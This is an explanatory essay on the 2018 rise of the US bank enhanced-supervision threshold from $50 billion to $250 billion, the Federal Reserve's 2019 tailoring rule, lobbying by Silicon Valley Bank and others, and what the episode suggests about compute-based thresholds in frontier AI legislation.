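# The 2018 increase in the US bank size threshold and what it shows about thresholds in AI law

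## Thresholds in law, and the argument from banks to AI

President Donald Trump signed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (the 2018 Act) on 24 May 2018. It raised the size at which a bank automatically comes under enhanced supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Enhanced supervision means the stricter rules on capital, liquidity, stress tests and planning that Congress created for large banks in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. In 2015, its chief executive, Greg Becker, had urged the government to raise the threshold (Fortune, 2023).

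The 2018 increase is relevant to artificial intelligence because laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also use numerical thresholds. These are usually based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and some laws add the developer's annual revenue. AI developers lobby legislators as banks do, and some people fear that legislators will raise the AI thresholds as they raised the $50 billion threshold for banks. Whether the bank case supports that fear depends on several claims, some about banking history and some about how far AI resembles banking.

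### Why legislators use numbers

A threshold is a number in a law above which extra duties apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and gives those that exceed the value more scrutiny than those that don't. Many US laws use thresholds. A business with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue is exempt from the record-keeping duties of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and one with ten or fewer employees need not keep certain logs of workplace injuries. One of the Clean Air Act's permit programmes sets its threshold at 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year for some kinds of plant and 250 tons for the rest.

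Numerical thresholds are attractive partly because a firm can check its own accounts to see whether the duties apply, often well before they do. This also makes the rule easy to administer. In the same part of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress used both a threshold and the obvious alternative, case-by-case designation. Banks came under enhanced supervision automatically at $50 billion, while most other financial firms came under it only if a council of regulators designated them individually. The Congressional Research Service's *The $50 Billion Threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act* described designation as slow, reversible and open to legal challenge. Only one firm was under designation when it was written.

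Thresholds also exempt small firms, which are burdened most by the fixed costs of compliance (lawyers, reports, a risk officer), and reduce the regulator's workload. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect officials' time and technical competence to be scarce in AI even if money is not, and want the threshold high enough to keep officials' attention on the few firms where it is most needed.

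Legislators can seldom measure directly what they care about. With banks, they feared that one failure would cause others to fail. That risk depends on how complex a bank is and how closely other institutions depend on it, and total assets are only an easily measured proxy for it. In *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, Labonte and Perkins (2017) looked at the banks above and slightly below $50 billion in assets for a natural break between dangerous and harmless ones. They found none, since each bank was only a little bigger than the next and the banks differed in many other ways. Regulators have a finer measure for the very largest banks, a score built from 12 indicators, but it has no clear cut-off either. At the time, no bank with less than $200 billion in assets had a high score, although some banks below that size had significant activity on at least one indicator.

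Any threshold covers some firms that do not pose the risk (over-inclusion) and misses some that do (under-inclusion). Raising it reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion. Legislators can reduce both somewhat by adding a second test or by letting a regulator bring in individual firms below the threshold, though the Congressional Research Service analysts thought such hybrids would ease the drawbacks without removing them.

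A threshold that is appropriate when legislators write it can also become outdated. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, give the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that number. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly to avoid harming American computer makers, but the measure itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The computer industry stood to gain from every increase, but there was also a good technical reason for each one, so the industry's support for raising the threshold does not by itself show that raising it was wrong.

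A threshold gives firms something definite to lobby about. As *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* points out, a bank that grows from $10 billion to $10.1 billion in assets faces new supervision, caps on its debit-card fees and new fixed costs all at once. A bank just below the threshold therefore has a reason to stop growing, and a bank at or just past it has a reason to get the number changed. The think tank that published the paper, the International Center for Law & Economics, warns in a longer paper (2026) that financial thresholds can become focal points for lobbying and avoidance. It is a critic of these rules, but the incentive it describes is clear from how much a bank's obligations increase with a small amount of growth.

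### How a bank fails

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw on demand and puts much of the money into loans and bonds that are repaid over years. A bank with $15 in cash and $85 in long-term bonds has $100 of assets. If it owes its depositors $90, the remaining $10 is its capital, which belongs to the shareholders. If the assets lose more than $10 in value, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. Separately, the bank needs liquidity, meaning cash and assets it can quickly sell at close to full price, to pay depositors who withdraw their money.

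If interest rates then rise, new bonds pay more, so the bank's old ones would sell for less, say 12 percent less. That is a loss of $10.20, slightly more than the bank's $10 of capital. The bank can avoid taking the loss if it can hold the bonds until they mature, because they will still pay out in full. But if depositors ask for $30, its cash covers only half, and it has to sell bonds at a loss. Selling all of them would leave it with $89.80 in cash, less than the $90 it owes depositors. The last depositors to withdraw would not get all their money back, so each does best to leave early, and a rumour can be enough to start a run. Deposit insurance weakens this motive, but in the United States it covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and a company with a payroll to meet may keep far more than that in its account.

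Supervisors set minimum levels of capital and, for large banks, of liquid assets. They also use stress tests, which calculate whether a bank would stay solvent in a specified bad scenario, such as a deep recession. The result depends on the scenario, so a bank might pass a test based on a recession, in which interest rates usually fall, and still be exposed to the kind of rate rise that caused the bank in the example to fail.

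### What training compute is, and why it appears in AI laws

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second and so executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Roughly 10,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year would reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Newer chips are faster, but this estimate gives an idea of who could reach the threshold and what they would have to spend.

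Lawmakers chose this measure because of scaling laws. As training compute rises, a model's prediction errors fall fairly predictably, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on them. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, that the company that owns the data centre can check the figure, and that a high threshold exempts small developers because compute is expensive. Tests of a model's capabilities measure the risk more directly, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a legal trigger based on dangerous behaviour would give developers a reason not to look for it.

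Compute is nonetheless a weak proxy, and in one respect weaker than bank assets. Bullock and colleagues describe it as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A compute threshold also goes out of date in two ways. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so dangerous models may come to fall below the threshold, while cheaper chips bring a growing number of ordinary developers above it. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, accept that regulators might have good reason to lower or raise one. They recommend using compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what the developer must then do. They estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a threshold set at ten times the compute of the largest training run would last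 around 20 months before a new run reached it.

### The argument in six steps

Several writers have made parts of the argument from banks to AI, and the banking part is common. *How 2018 Regulatory Rollbacks Set the Stage*, from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, traces events from bank lobbying through the 2018 Act to the collapse of SVB. The economist Dean Baker told The Intercept (2023) that the failure was "100 percent avoidable" and blamed the higher threshold for freeing the bank from regular stress tests. Others blamed the collapse on too much regulation, as McClane (2025) notes in the *University of Illinois Law Review*.

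*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) makes an early comparison between banks and AI developers. It suggests that regulators could require the leading AI developers to spend proportionately on safety research, just as large banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan liken the systemic risks of widely used AI systems to those of large financial institutions, and cite size-based financial rules as a precedent for regulating AI developers as firms. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues present the $250 billion bank threshold, which the 2018 Act put in place, and the 10^26 FLOP threshold for AI as two examples of the same device. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment. It translates six mechanisms of post-crisis banking rules into AI equivalents and discusses industry lobbying as one of seven ways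 the scheme could fail. Mehta cites the council that designates non-bank firms as evidence that politics can change such rules, since it tightened its framework in 2023 and proposed to undo part of that in 2026.

Linked by the 2018 Act, these pieces form the following argument. It is a reconstruction, and none of the writers above necessarily endorses all of it.

1. The bank threshold rose in 2018 because banks lobbied for it.
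2. The rise removed safeguards from banks that later failed.
3. Those safeguards would have prevented the failures or softened them.
4. AI thresholds are like the bank threshold in the respects that matter.
5. Lobbying can raise AI thresholds too.
6. So legislators should build AI laws to resist it.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims about American banking, and some are easier to check than others. Comparing the rules from before and after the change shows whether SVB lost safeguards. The public record shows that banks lobbied, but step 1 also claims that Congress raised the threshold because of the lobbying. Congress might have raised it without much prompting, since many people thought it was too low. The claim that the safeguards would have helped is the hardest to check, because it requires working out how SVB would have looked under the stricter rules and whether its supervisors would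 have acted on what they saw.

Step 4 likens AI to banking, presumably because in both industries a few firms gain a great deal from a higher threshold, while the people who bear the risk are many and unorganised. Presumably it also means that the number is a rough proxy in both, so a firm asking for a change can always find a respectable reason. The comparison doesn't require an AI accident to resemble a bank run. Mehta, who borrows more from banking than anyone else here, points out that a central bank can lend during a panic, but there is no comparable remedy for an AI system that has gone wrong. That difference weakens the analogy, though if anything it makes a badly placed AI threshold more worrying.

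Step 5 is another factual claim, about AI politics, and is partly a forecast. The banking case supports it only through the similarity in step 4, but evidence from AI bills could support it directly.

The last step is a recommendation. It assumes, without support from the other five steps, that a threshold that is hard to raise does less harm than one that is easy to raise. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which is not lobbying for anyone, takes the other side. In comments on a draft of the California report, it argued that some threshold is necessary but any threshold will become obsolete, so legislators should make quick and regular updating a core part of the design. A provision that stops developers from getting the threshold raised could also stop a regulator from correcting it.

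The argument can keep some of its force even if one of its steps is wrong, depending on which step it is. If SVB would have failed under the old rules as well, the banking case provides little evidence of the harm a higher threshold does, but it may still show that lobbying can change a threshold. If instead Congress raised the threshold mainly because $50 billion was a poor proxy, the 2018 Act is an example of a legislature correcting its own mistake, and it counts in favour of thresholds that are easy to change.

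## What the 2018 Act and the 2019 rule changed

Before 2018, at least four thresholds separated large American banks from smaller ones. Congress had set only two of them, and some of the duties most relevant to SVB depended on the others, which regulators had set. The common summary of the 2018 Act, that Congress moved the "too big to fail" line for banks from $50 billion to $250 billion, has the right numbers but leaves out the other thresholds. Step 2 of the argument says that the increase removed safeguards from banks that later failed. To assess that claim, we need to know which threshold each safeguard depended on and who moved that threshold.

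### The duties under section 165

Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to set stricter standards for every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. A bank holding company is a company that owns one or more banks, and the threshold applies to the assets of the whole group.

The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)* describes the duties of a company above the threshold. The company had to run stress tests on itself, undergo another run by the Fed, and plan its capital accordingly. It had to keep enough liquid assets to get through a loss of funding, and write a resolution plan, or "living will", explaining how the authorities could safely wind it down if it failed. It also needed a chief risk officer and, if its shares were publicly traded, a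 board committee on risk. The risk committee and the company's own stress tests were required from $10 billion, well below the $50 billion threshold for the other duties.

Other parts of the regime had little effect in practice. The Fed never finished a rule requiring banks to report their credit exposures. It published limits on how much a bank could have at stake with any single counterparty (a borrower or trading partner) only in August 2018, after the Act, and those limits start at $250 billion, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2019). Dodd-Frank also gave regulators emergency powers over banks above $50 billion, such as blocking a merger or limiting a bank's debt to 15 times its equity. Regulators had never used these powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks*. A list of every provision that used the $50 billion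 figure therefore overstates what a $60 billion bank had to do day to day.

Before the 2018 Act, the Fed could already apply lighter standards to less risky banks. It could also raise the threshold for some duties, though not for stress tests or risk committees, if the council of regulators that designates non-bank firms recommended it.

### Three bands in place of one threshold

Much of section 401 of the *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (2018) replaces $50 billion with $250 billion. A few additions divide the banks that section 165 had covered into three bands.

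Banks with $250 billion or more in assets and global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) of any size stayed under enhanced supervision automatically. Regulators use the score mentioned earlier to identify G-SIBs, the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Eight American banks were G-SIBs in 2018. One of them, State Street, had $236 billion in assets and would have dropped into the band below without the G-SIB provision.

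Banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets left the regime almost entirely. Their one remaining requirement was to have a risk committee, because Congress raised the threshold for that duty only to $50 billion, from $10 billion.

In the middle band, from $100 billion to $250 billion, enhanced supervision stopped being automatic, but the Fed could reimpose any section 165 standard on one bank by order or on a class of banks by rule. It first had to find that the standard was appropriate either to limit risks to the country's financial stability or to promote the bank's "safety and soundness". It also had to consider the bank's size, complexity, riskiness, capital structure and activities. The second purpose makes this a fairly low bar, since the Fed does not have to show that a bank's failure would hurt anyone else. Still, the Fed now had to justify applying standards that had been mandatory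 before the Act.

Congress still required the Fed to run supervisory stress tests on banks in the middle band, but changed their frequency from annual to "periodic" without defining the period. These tests measure capital, so they do not show whether a bank could pay its depositors in a run.

Congress raised the threshold for company-run stress tests 25-fold, from $10 billion to $250 billion, so SVB, which had run one every year since 2014, no longer had to. Congress also cut the minimum number of stress scenarios from three to two. By changing one "may" to "shall", it required the Fed to adjust its standards to the risks of different banks, which the Fed had previously been allowed but not required to do.

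The changes took effect for banks below $100 billion on 24 May 2018, when the President signed the Act. They took effect for larger banks 18 months later, in November 2019, although the Fed could exempt banks below $250 billion sooner.

The Congressional Research Service listed the companies in each band, using their assets at the end of September 2017. Of the 38 companies, 13 stayed under automatic coverage, 20 were in the middle band and five were in the lowest. Four of those five (Discover, Comerica, Zions and CIT) were American. The fifth, BBVA Compass, had a foreign parent with more than $250 billion in assets worldwide, so its release was less clear-cut. Nine of the 20 in the middle band were also American arms of foreign banks, and Congress stated that the Act did not change the Fed's existing rule for foreign banks of that size. SVB's parent was not yet among the 38. It had passed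 $50 billion, but enhanced supervision started only after four consecutive quarters above the threshold.

So 25 companies lost automatic coverage, but few of them escaped enhanced supervision entirely. The phrase "too big to fail" fits the old threshold badly for another reason. One argument for a low, automatic threshold was that it would cover many ordinary banks, so investors would be less likely to think the government would rescue every bank on the list than if the list were shorter and included only bigger banks.

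The Congressional Budget Office told Congress that it expected section 401 to add $114 million to the deficit over ten years, partly through lost fees and partly because a large bank would be slightly more likely to fail. The estimate was small because the office thought the change in probability was small, not because it thought a failure would cost little.

### What the Federal Reserve chose in 2019

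The Act changed the statute but not the regulations written under it. Woodall, Eitel and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *"Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act" is Enacted*, a law-firm memo from the day of signing, that the agencies would have to amend the regulations themselves. The Federal Reserve proposed its changes for American banks in October 2018. The final 2019 rule, *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (Federal Reserve, 2019), often called the tailoring rule, took effect on 31 December 2019.

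It sorts banks with at least $100 billion in assets by five indicators of risk. The first is size. The second is cross-border activity, which adds what a bank is owed abroad to what it owes there. The third is short-term wholesale funding: money due within a year, mostly from institutions rather than households, with more weight on the kinds most likely to leave in a panic. The fourth is the assets of subsidiaries that are not banks, and the fifth is exposure that does not appear on the balance sheet, such as promised loans that customers have not yet drawn. The categories are:

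- Category I: the American G-SIBs.
- Category II: other banks with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity.
- Category III: other banks with at least $250 billion in assets, or at least $75 billion in any one of the remaining three indicators.
- Category IV: all other banks with at least $100 billion in assets.

A single high risk indicator can put a bank in a stricter category. For example, a bank with $150 billion in assets and $80 billion in short-term wholesale funding goes into Category III, alongside banks twice its size. The Fed chose $75 billion as the threshold because it equals between 30 and 75 percent of the assets of a bank in the middle band, so a bank that reaches it has a substantial concentration of that risk. In this respect the rule was stricter than what came before, because it extended the counterparty limits to some banks below $250 billion.

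The typical bank in the middle band fell into Category IV, which received most of the relief. The table shows the section 165 duties and the related capital plan before the Act and after the 2019 rule. A middle-band bank with one of the high indicators would face the stricter duties of Category II or III.

| Duty | Before the 2018 Act | After: $50–100 billion | After: $100–250 billion (Category IV) | After: $250 billion or more |
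|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk committee (listed companies) | From $10 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stress test run by the Fed | From $50 billion, yearly | No | Every two years | Yearly |
| Stress test run by the company | From $10 billion, yearly; from $50 billion, twice a year | No | No | Yearly; every two years in Category III |
| Capital plan | From $50 billion, yearly | No | Yearly | Yearly |
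| Internal liquidity stress test | From $50 billion, monthly | No | Quarterly | Monthly |
| Resolution plan for the holding company | From $50 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Limit on exposure to one counterparty | $50 billion in the statute, but no limit in force | No | No | Yes |

Category IV banks could also calculate their collateral monthly instead of weekly, and monitor fewer aspects of their cash position during the day. Removing the resolution plan requirement had only a partial effect, because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, still required a plan from the insured bank itself under a rule that the Act did not affect.

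People who commented on the Fed's proposal disagreed about how much of this Congress had required. Some argued that the Act did not require any change for banks above $100 billion. Others argued that Congress had meant to exempt banks below $250 billion from most of the standards, and that the Fed could not apply those standards to a bank because of its size alone. The Fed took a middle position. It held that the Act allowed it to cover a whole class of banks by rule, and that size was a legitimate reason to do so because bigger banks are harder to manage and do more harm when they fail.

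The Fed's position seems the better reading of the text, which refers to "bank holding companies" in the plural and lists size among the factors to consider. On that reading, the Fed was responsible for much of the detail. Congress required "periodic" stress tests, and the Fed chose every two years. Congress removed the automatic requirement for liquidity stress tests, and the Fed restored it as a quarterly requirement, though it could have made the finding needed for a monthly one. The Fed could also have kept the resolution plans. The Act did push the Fed towards lighter treatment of less risky banks, but let it decide how much lighter.

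The Fed said it was applying lighter rules to Category IV banks because they were simpler and had more stable funding. It wrote that they "generally are less prone to funding disruptions, even under stress conditions". SVB was a Category IV bank when its depositors ran in 2023. Some commenters on the rule had objected that testing banks every two years would let them take more risk between tests, and one wanted the Fed to wait until the existing rules had been through a full business cycle.

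The Fed's evidence also gave some reason for caution. To defend using size as an indicator, the Fed cited a staff estimate that stress at one bank with $100 billion in deposits would reduce quarterly growth in US output by about 107 percent, enough to turn growth slightly negative. Stress at five banks with $20 billion each would reduce it by about 22 percent. One commenter criticised the statistics behind this estimate, and it is probably best to rely only on its direction. But if the estimate is even roughly right, banks at the bottom of the middle band were already big enough to affect the whole economy.

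Several commenters asked the Fed to index its new thresholds, so that they would rise each year with inflation, GDP or the size of the banking system. The Fed declined, saying that indexing would add complexity and uncertainty and that the $100 billion and $250 billion figures were in the statute. It promised to review the thresholds periodically and propose changes for public comment. In the same Act, Congress set a $10 million limit for certain venture capital funds (Section 504) and required that it be adjusted for inflation every five years. Section 401, which sets the bank thresholds, has no such provision, so they become stricter in real terms each year until Congress changes them.

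### Liquidity and capital rules that regulators had set themselves

Two of the safeguards that come up most often in discussions of SVB did not start at $50 billion, before or after the Act.

One is the full liquidity coverage ratio, which divides a bank's liquid assets by the cash it would lose in a 30-day stress and must be at least 100 percent. The other is the requirement to count unrealised losses in capital. A loss on a bond is unrealised until the bank sells the bond. Some banks have to subtract such losses from their capital straight away, at least for bonds they have classified as available for sale, while others may leave them out. The example bank from earlier has $10 of capital and $85 of bonds that have fallen by 12 percent. It still reports $10 of capital if it may leave the loss out, but none if it has to count the loss and all its bonds are available for sale.

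Both requirements came from rules that the banking agencies adopted in 2013 and 2014, drawing on the international agreement known as Basel III. The agencies chose the threshold themselves. The requirements applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure, according to *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (2019), by the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets that met neither test faced only a weaker, "modified" liquidity ratio.

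In that 2019 document, a companion to the Fed's own rule, the three agencies replaced the old test with the four categories. The change had these results for a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets:

| Agency requirement | Before: under $10 billion in foreign exposure | Before: $10 billion or more in foreign exposure | After: Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Modified version | Full version | None, unless short-term wholesale funding reaches $50 billion; then a version set at 70 percent |
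| Unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds | May leave out of capital | Must count in capital | May leave out of capital |
| Supplementary leverage ratio (capital as a share of total exposure, with no adjustment for risk) | None | At least 3 percent | None |

Under the old agency rules, a bank with $150 billion in assets and $20 billion in foreign exposure had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio and count its unrealised losses. After 2019, if its other indicators were low, it was exempt from the ratio and could leave the losses out. Nothing in section 401 called for this. The decisive change was the removal of the $10 billion foreign exposure threshold for the strict rules. Its nearest replacement was a $75 billion threshold for cross-border activity. SVB never reached $250 billion in assets, but according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its failure, it had passed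 $10 billion in foreign exposure by the second quarter of 2020.

The line between what the Act changed and what the agencies changed is not entirely clear. Arnold & Porter's *Passage of the Economic Growth Act Modifies the Dodd-Frank Act* (2018), a law firm's advisory, raised the possibility that the liquidity coverage ratio was legally a way of carrying out section 165, in which case the Act might have made it inapplicable to banks below $250 billion unless the agencies imposed it again. The Act's text gives some reason to doubt this. Congress changed the ratio by name in section 403, which told the agencies to let banks count certain municipal bonds towards it, but that section did not address which banks the ratio covered.

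Even if the agencies were legally free to keep the old test, the Act made it less likely that they would. Woodall and colleagues predicted in May 2018 that the agencies would bring rules based on other legal powers into line with the new thresholds, and gave the Fed's capital planning rule as the most important example. The 2019 rule raised the threshold for capital planning to $100 billion, and the ABA Banking Journal later reported further changes to fit the capital planning rule to Category IV. The agencies also described their companion rule as consistent with section 165 as amended by Congress. It is hard to say what they would have done without the Act, but they had the power to loosen these rules before 2018 and had not used it in this way.

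The Federal Reserve's 2023 review compared SVB's requirements as a Category IV bank with those it would have faced without the Act, the 2019 rule and the related rules. It concluded that together these changes had produced a weaker framework for a bank like SVB, but it did not estimate the Act's share of the effect. Repealing section 401 alone would have restored the yearly supervisory stress tests, the company-run tests and the resolution plan. It would not have restored the full liquidity ratio or the counting of unrealised losses for a bank of SVB's size, because those depended on the $10 billion foreign-exposure test, which the agencies had abolished. The loss of the safeguards therefore resulted from the regulators' decisions as well as the vote in Congress.

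## Was the bank threshold raised by lobbying or because it was wrong?

There was a good case for raising the $50 billion threshold, but a much weaker one for raising it by $200 billion. Lobbying is therefore a more plausible explanation for the size of the increase than for the decision to raise the threshold at all. The obvious evidence for step 1 of the argument, that the threshold rose because banks lobbied for it, is that Silicon Valley Bank asked Congress for a $250 billion threshold in 2015 and Congress enacted one in 2018. But a Federal Reserve governor, who did not represent a bank, had suggested a higher threshold in 2014, and one of the two main sponsors of the Dodd-Frank Act later called $50 billion a mistake.

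### What the banks asked for

Becker submitted a written statement for the second of the Senate Banking Committee's two hearings on regional banks in March 2015. The Lever, an investigative news outlet, published extracts after SVB failed. Becker told the senators that SVB would soon reach $50 billion in assets and that $250 billion was a more appropriate threshold. Otherwise, he wrote, the bank would have to spend money on compliance that it could have lent to young companies, and this would not make it much safer given "the low risk profile of our activities and business model". Several other bank executives made the same request, according to Mother Jones (2023).

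Over the next three years SVB spent more than $500,000 on federal lobbying. Its disclosures list the Systemic Risk Designation Improvement Act of 2015, a forerunner of the 2018 Act. In 2016 Becker hosted a fundraiser at his home for Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Banking Committee who later voted for the 2018 Act. The bank's political action committee gave Warner's campaigns $10,000 across two election cycles. The Intercept found that one of SVB's lobbyists on the 2018 bill had worked for Kevin McCarthy, the House majority leader who helped pass it. The lobbyist worked on the bill from October 2017 until it became law.

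These records show that SVB lobbied for the change, but not what its lobbyists said or whether they changed anyone's vote. Some of the lobbying that became public in 2023 also had little to do with the threshold. *SVB and First Republic CEOs lobbied for weaker financial oversight* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Becker had chaired TechNet, a trade group that lobbied on the Dodd-Frank Act. TechNet was interested in a section on consumers' access to their own financial data.

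Bigger banks did more of the public lobbying. At the second hearing, the treasurer of Regions Bank, which had $120 billion in assets, testified for a coalition called the Regional Bank Group. The Senate Banking Committee's published record, *Examining the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks* (2016), also contains submissions from Fifth Third Bank, a trade group for foreign banks, and two other coalitions of mid-sized banks. The committee's Republican chairman, Richard Shelby, came from Alabama, where Regions has its headquarters, and its senior Democrat, Sherrod Brown, came from Ohio, which had three large regional banks.

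Many in the industry would have preferred no threshold at all. Frank Keating, the head of the American Bankers Association, wrote that Congress should go beyond "arbitrary numerical thresholds" and let regulators judge each bank by its business model and risks (ABA Banking Journal, 2015). The 2017 version of the Systemic Risk Designation Improvement Act would have covered the G-SIBs automatically and left regulators to designate any other bank case by case. Becker got the number he had asked for, but the industry as a whole had to compromise. Congress kept a threshold, and it kept the Fed's stress tests for banks above $100 billion.

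The timing also suggests that lobbying was not enough. The banks made the same case in 2015, but the bill they supported did not become law. Raising the threshold took an election that gave Republicans the presidency and both houses of Congress, and even then the Senate bill needed Democratic votes.

### The votes and the public case

The Senate passed the bill on 14 March 2018 by 67 votes to 31, with support from 50 Republicans and 17 members of the Democratic caucus. The House passed it on 22 May by 258 to 159, with 33 Democrats in favour. Before the President signed it, Democrats on Congress's Joint Economic Committee warned that SVB and banks of its size would escape nearly all of the enhanced rules, so members had some notice of the change's effects.

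McCarthy said the reforms would help the economy "by making community banks stronger". Community banks are usually defined as those with less than $10 billion in assets, so the $50 billion threshold had never applied to them. Other parts of the bill helped them, including a simpler capital rule for banks below $10 billion. Members voted on the whole bill, so it's impossible to tell from the vote totals how many would have supported the threshold increase alone.

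While others presented it as a bill for small banks, the sponsors openly defended the increase as relief for regional banks such as SunTrust and Fifth Third, according to the Washington Examiner's *Budget office*, a news report on the bill's expected cost. This argument was more candid but awkward, because both banks had needed government money to get through the financial crisis, as the Bangor Daily News' *Senate banking bill would boost the chances of more bank bailouts* (2018) pointed out.

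### The independent case for a higher threshold

Nobody had fully justified the $50 billion threshold. Shelby complained at the 2015 hearing that no legislator or regulator had explained where the number came from. The banking lawyer Satish Kini (2015) told a House committee that, as far as he knew, Congress had cited no economic study in choosing it. One explanation, which Labonte and Perkins attribute to a banking trade group, is that an early Senate draft of the Dodd-Frank Act would have had the Fed supervise only banks above $50 billion. The senators dropped that plan, but the number stayed in the bill and was used for a different purpose.

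Another explanation is that Congress set the threshold low on purpose, so that the banks above it would not look like a list of banks too big to fail. If so, Congress meant to cover some harmless banks, and finding them above the threshold does not prove that it made a mistake. Brown took a similar view in 2015, saying the rules had never been meant only for banks whose failure could bring down the system.

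The most useful evidence probably comes from Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor who led its work on bank regulation after the crisis. In a speech ten months before Becker's statement, *Rethinking the Aims of Prudential Regulation* (Tarullo 2014), he suggested raising the threshold to "$100 billion, perhaps". He did not think banks between $50 billion and $100 billion needed to write resolution plans or go through the Fed's elaborate stress tests. At the Senate Banking Committee's first hearing in March 2015, he added that these tests cost both the Fed and the banks a good deal, and that the safety benefits for banks of this size seemed "rather limited". The Fed could adapt most of its other standards to smaller banks, but stress tests were harder to adapt because the law required the same three scenarios for every bank subject to them.

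Tarullo was much less willing to free the larger regional banks from the stricter rules. Executives of some sizeable banks had described their firms to him as community banks with bigger balance sheets. He replied that a few of them were large enough to hurt the rest of the financial system if they failed. About 80 American banks had more than $10 billion in assets but were not G-SIBs, and they held over a third of commercial bank assets. He also worried that if several of these banks came under pressure at once, businesses in whole regions could lose access to credit, even without a wider financial crisis.

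Barney Frank, the former congressman whose name is on the Dodd-Frank Act, said in a radio interview in November 2016 that $50 billion was "too low" and a "mistake". He suggested $125 billion and regretted that Congress had not indexed the threshold to inflation, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Dodd-Frank Author* (2016). Frank had joined the board of Signature Bank, a growing New York bank, in 2015, and was still on it when the bank failed two days after SVB. Signature had no holding company, and most of section 165 applied only to holding companies, so his stake in this threshold was smaller than it looks. But he still had a personal interest in lighter rules for mid-sized banks, so his opinion deserves less weight than Tarullo's.

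Some evidence also suggests that the threshold affected how banks behaved. CFO magazine reported that in 2014 the chief executive of New York Community Bancorp, which was approaching $50 billion, said he did not want to "tiptoe" across that line. Hou and Warusawitharana (2018) looked for the same reluctance in the data in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, a Federal Reserve staff note on thresholds that stay at the same dollar figure while prices and the economy grow. They counted banks within 20 percent of the threshold on either side, before the crisis (2003 to 2006) and after the new rules (2015 to 2017). The average ratio of banks just below $50 billion to banks just above it rose from 1.6 to 2.4. At $25 billion, where no important rule began, the ratio stayed at 1.4.

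The result for $50 billion rests on very few banks. In the later period there were on average 3.4 just below the threshold and 1.8 just above it, so a single merger could change the ratio noticeably. The evidence of bunching at $10 billion is more convincing, with an average of 22.6 banks below and 8.1 above. Hou and Warusawitharana also found that the number of banks between $50 billion and $250 billion had not grown since 2009. This weakens the argument that inflation was bringing more and more ordinary banks under the regime, although they note that banks may have limited their growth to avoid it. Their note appeared in July 2018, two months after the Act, so it could not have influenced Congress. They discuss remedies including periodic reviews and automatic inflation adjustments, which would have moved the threshold much less than the Act did.

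### How large an increase the evidence supported

If the $50 billion threshold had been indexed to US nominal GDP, which includes inflation, it would have risen to about $69 billion by 2018. Nominal GDP grew by a factor of about 1.37, from about $15.0 trillion in 2010 to $20.6 trillion in 2018, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Growth in nominal GDP therefore accounts for about $19 billion of the $200 billion increase in the threshold, or less than a tenth. GDP grew by about 4 percent a year over this period, and at that pace an indexed threshold would not have reached $250 billion until around 2050.

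This assumes that $50 billion was right in 2010, which is what Tarullo and Frank disputed. But the figures that people proposed at the time were mostly well below $250 billion:

| Proposal | Threshold | Position of the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Warren | Keep $50 billion | Senator on the Banking Committee |
| $50 billion indexed to GDP, 2010 to 2018 | About $69 billion | Calculation above |
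| Tarullo | About $100 billion | Federal Reserve governor |
| Arthur Wilmarth | $100 billion | Law professor |
| Barney Frank | $125 billion, indexed | Co-sponsor of Dodd-Frank, director of Signature Bank |
| Gary Cohn | At least $200 billion, or a different test | President Trump's chief economic adviser |
| Greg Becker | $250 billion | Chief executive of SVB |

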